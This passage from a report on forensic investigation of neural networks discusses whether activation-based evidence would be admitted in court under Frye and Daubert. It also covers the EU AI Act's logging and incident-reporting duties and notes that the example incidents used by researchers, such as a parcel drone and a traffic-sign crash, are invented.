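US courts long admitted scientific evidence mainly if scientists generally accepted it, a standard known as the Frye test. According to Baggili and Behzadan, the broader Daubert guidelines date from 1993. Activation methods do reasonably well on testing and peer review, since researchers have published many of them and tested them in laboratories. Error rates are a bigger problem because they come from collections of networks that may not resemble the drone's. General acceptance is also doubtful, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun say the field still lacks agreed standards of evidence and a clear vocabulary for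 uncertainty.

A judge or jury must also be able to follow the reasoning. The replay and the switched-off neuron are easier to follow because the examiner can show the same frame twice and point out that only one label changed. A low score from a nearest-neighbour comparison is harder to explain and easier to challenge.

The EU's AI Act affects which records will be available. It requires high-risk systems to have automatic event logs and technical documentation, and it sets rules for keeping the logs. Under Article 73, providers of these systems must report serious incidents. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system and identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU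 has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Event logs could supply the times, frames and outputs that the investigator needs to connect a suspicious neuron to the drop.

Researchers invented the incidents they use to explain these methods, including the parcel drone, the financial assistant and the traffic-sign crash. Oygenblik and colleagues mention negligence claims against Tesla as the kind of case in which an expert might present a recovered network, but the expert testimony they describe is part of their simulation. These examples show how an investigator could present activation evidence, but not whether a judge would admit it or how well it would withstand cross-examination.
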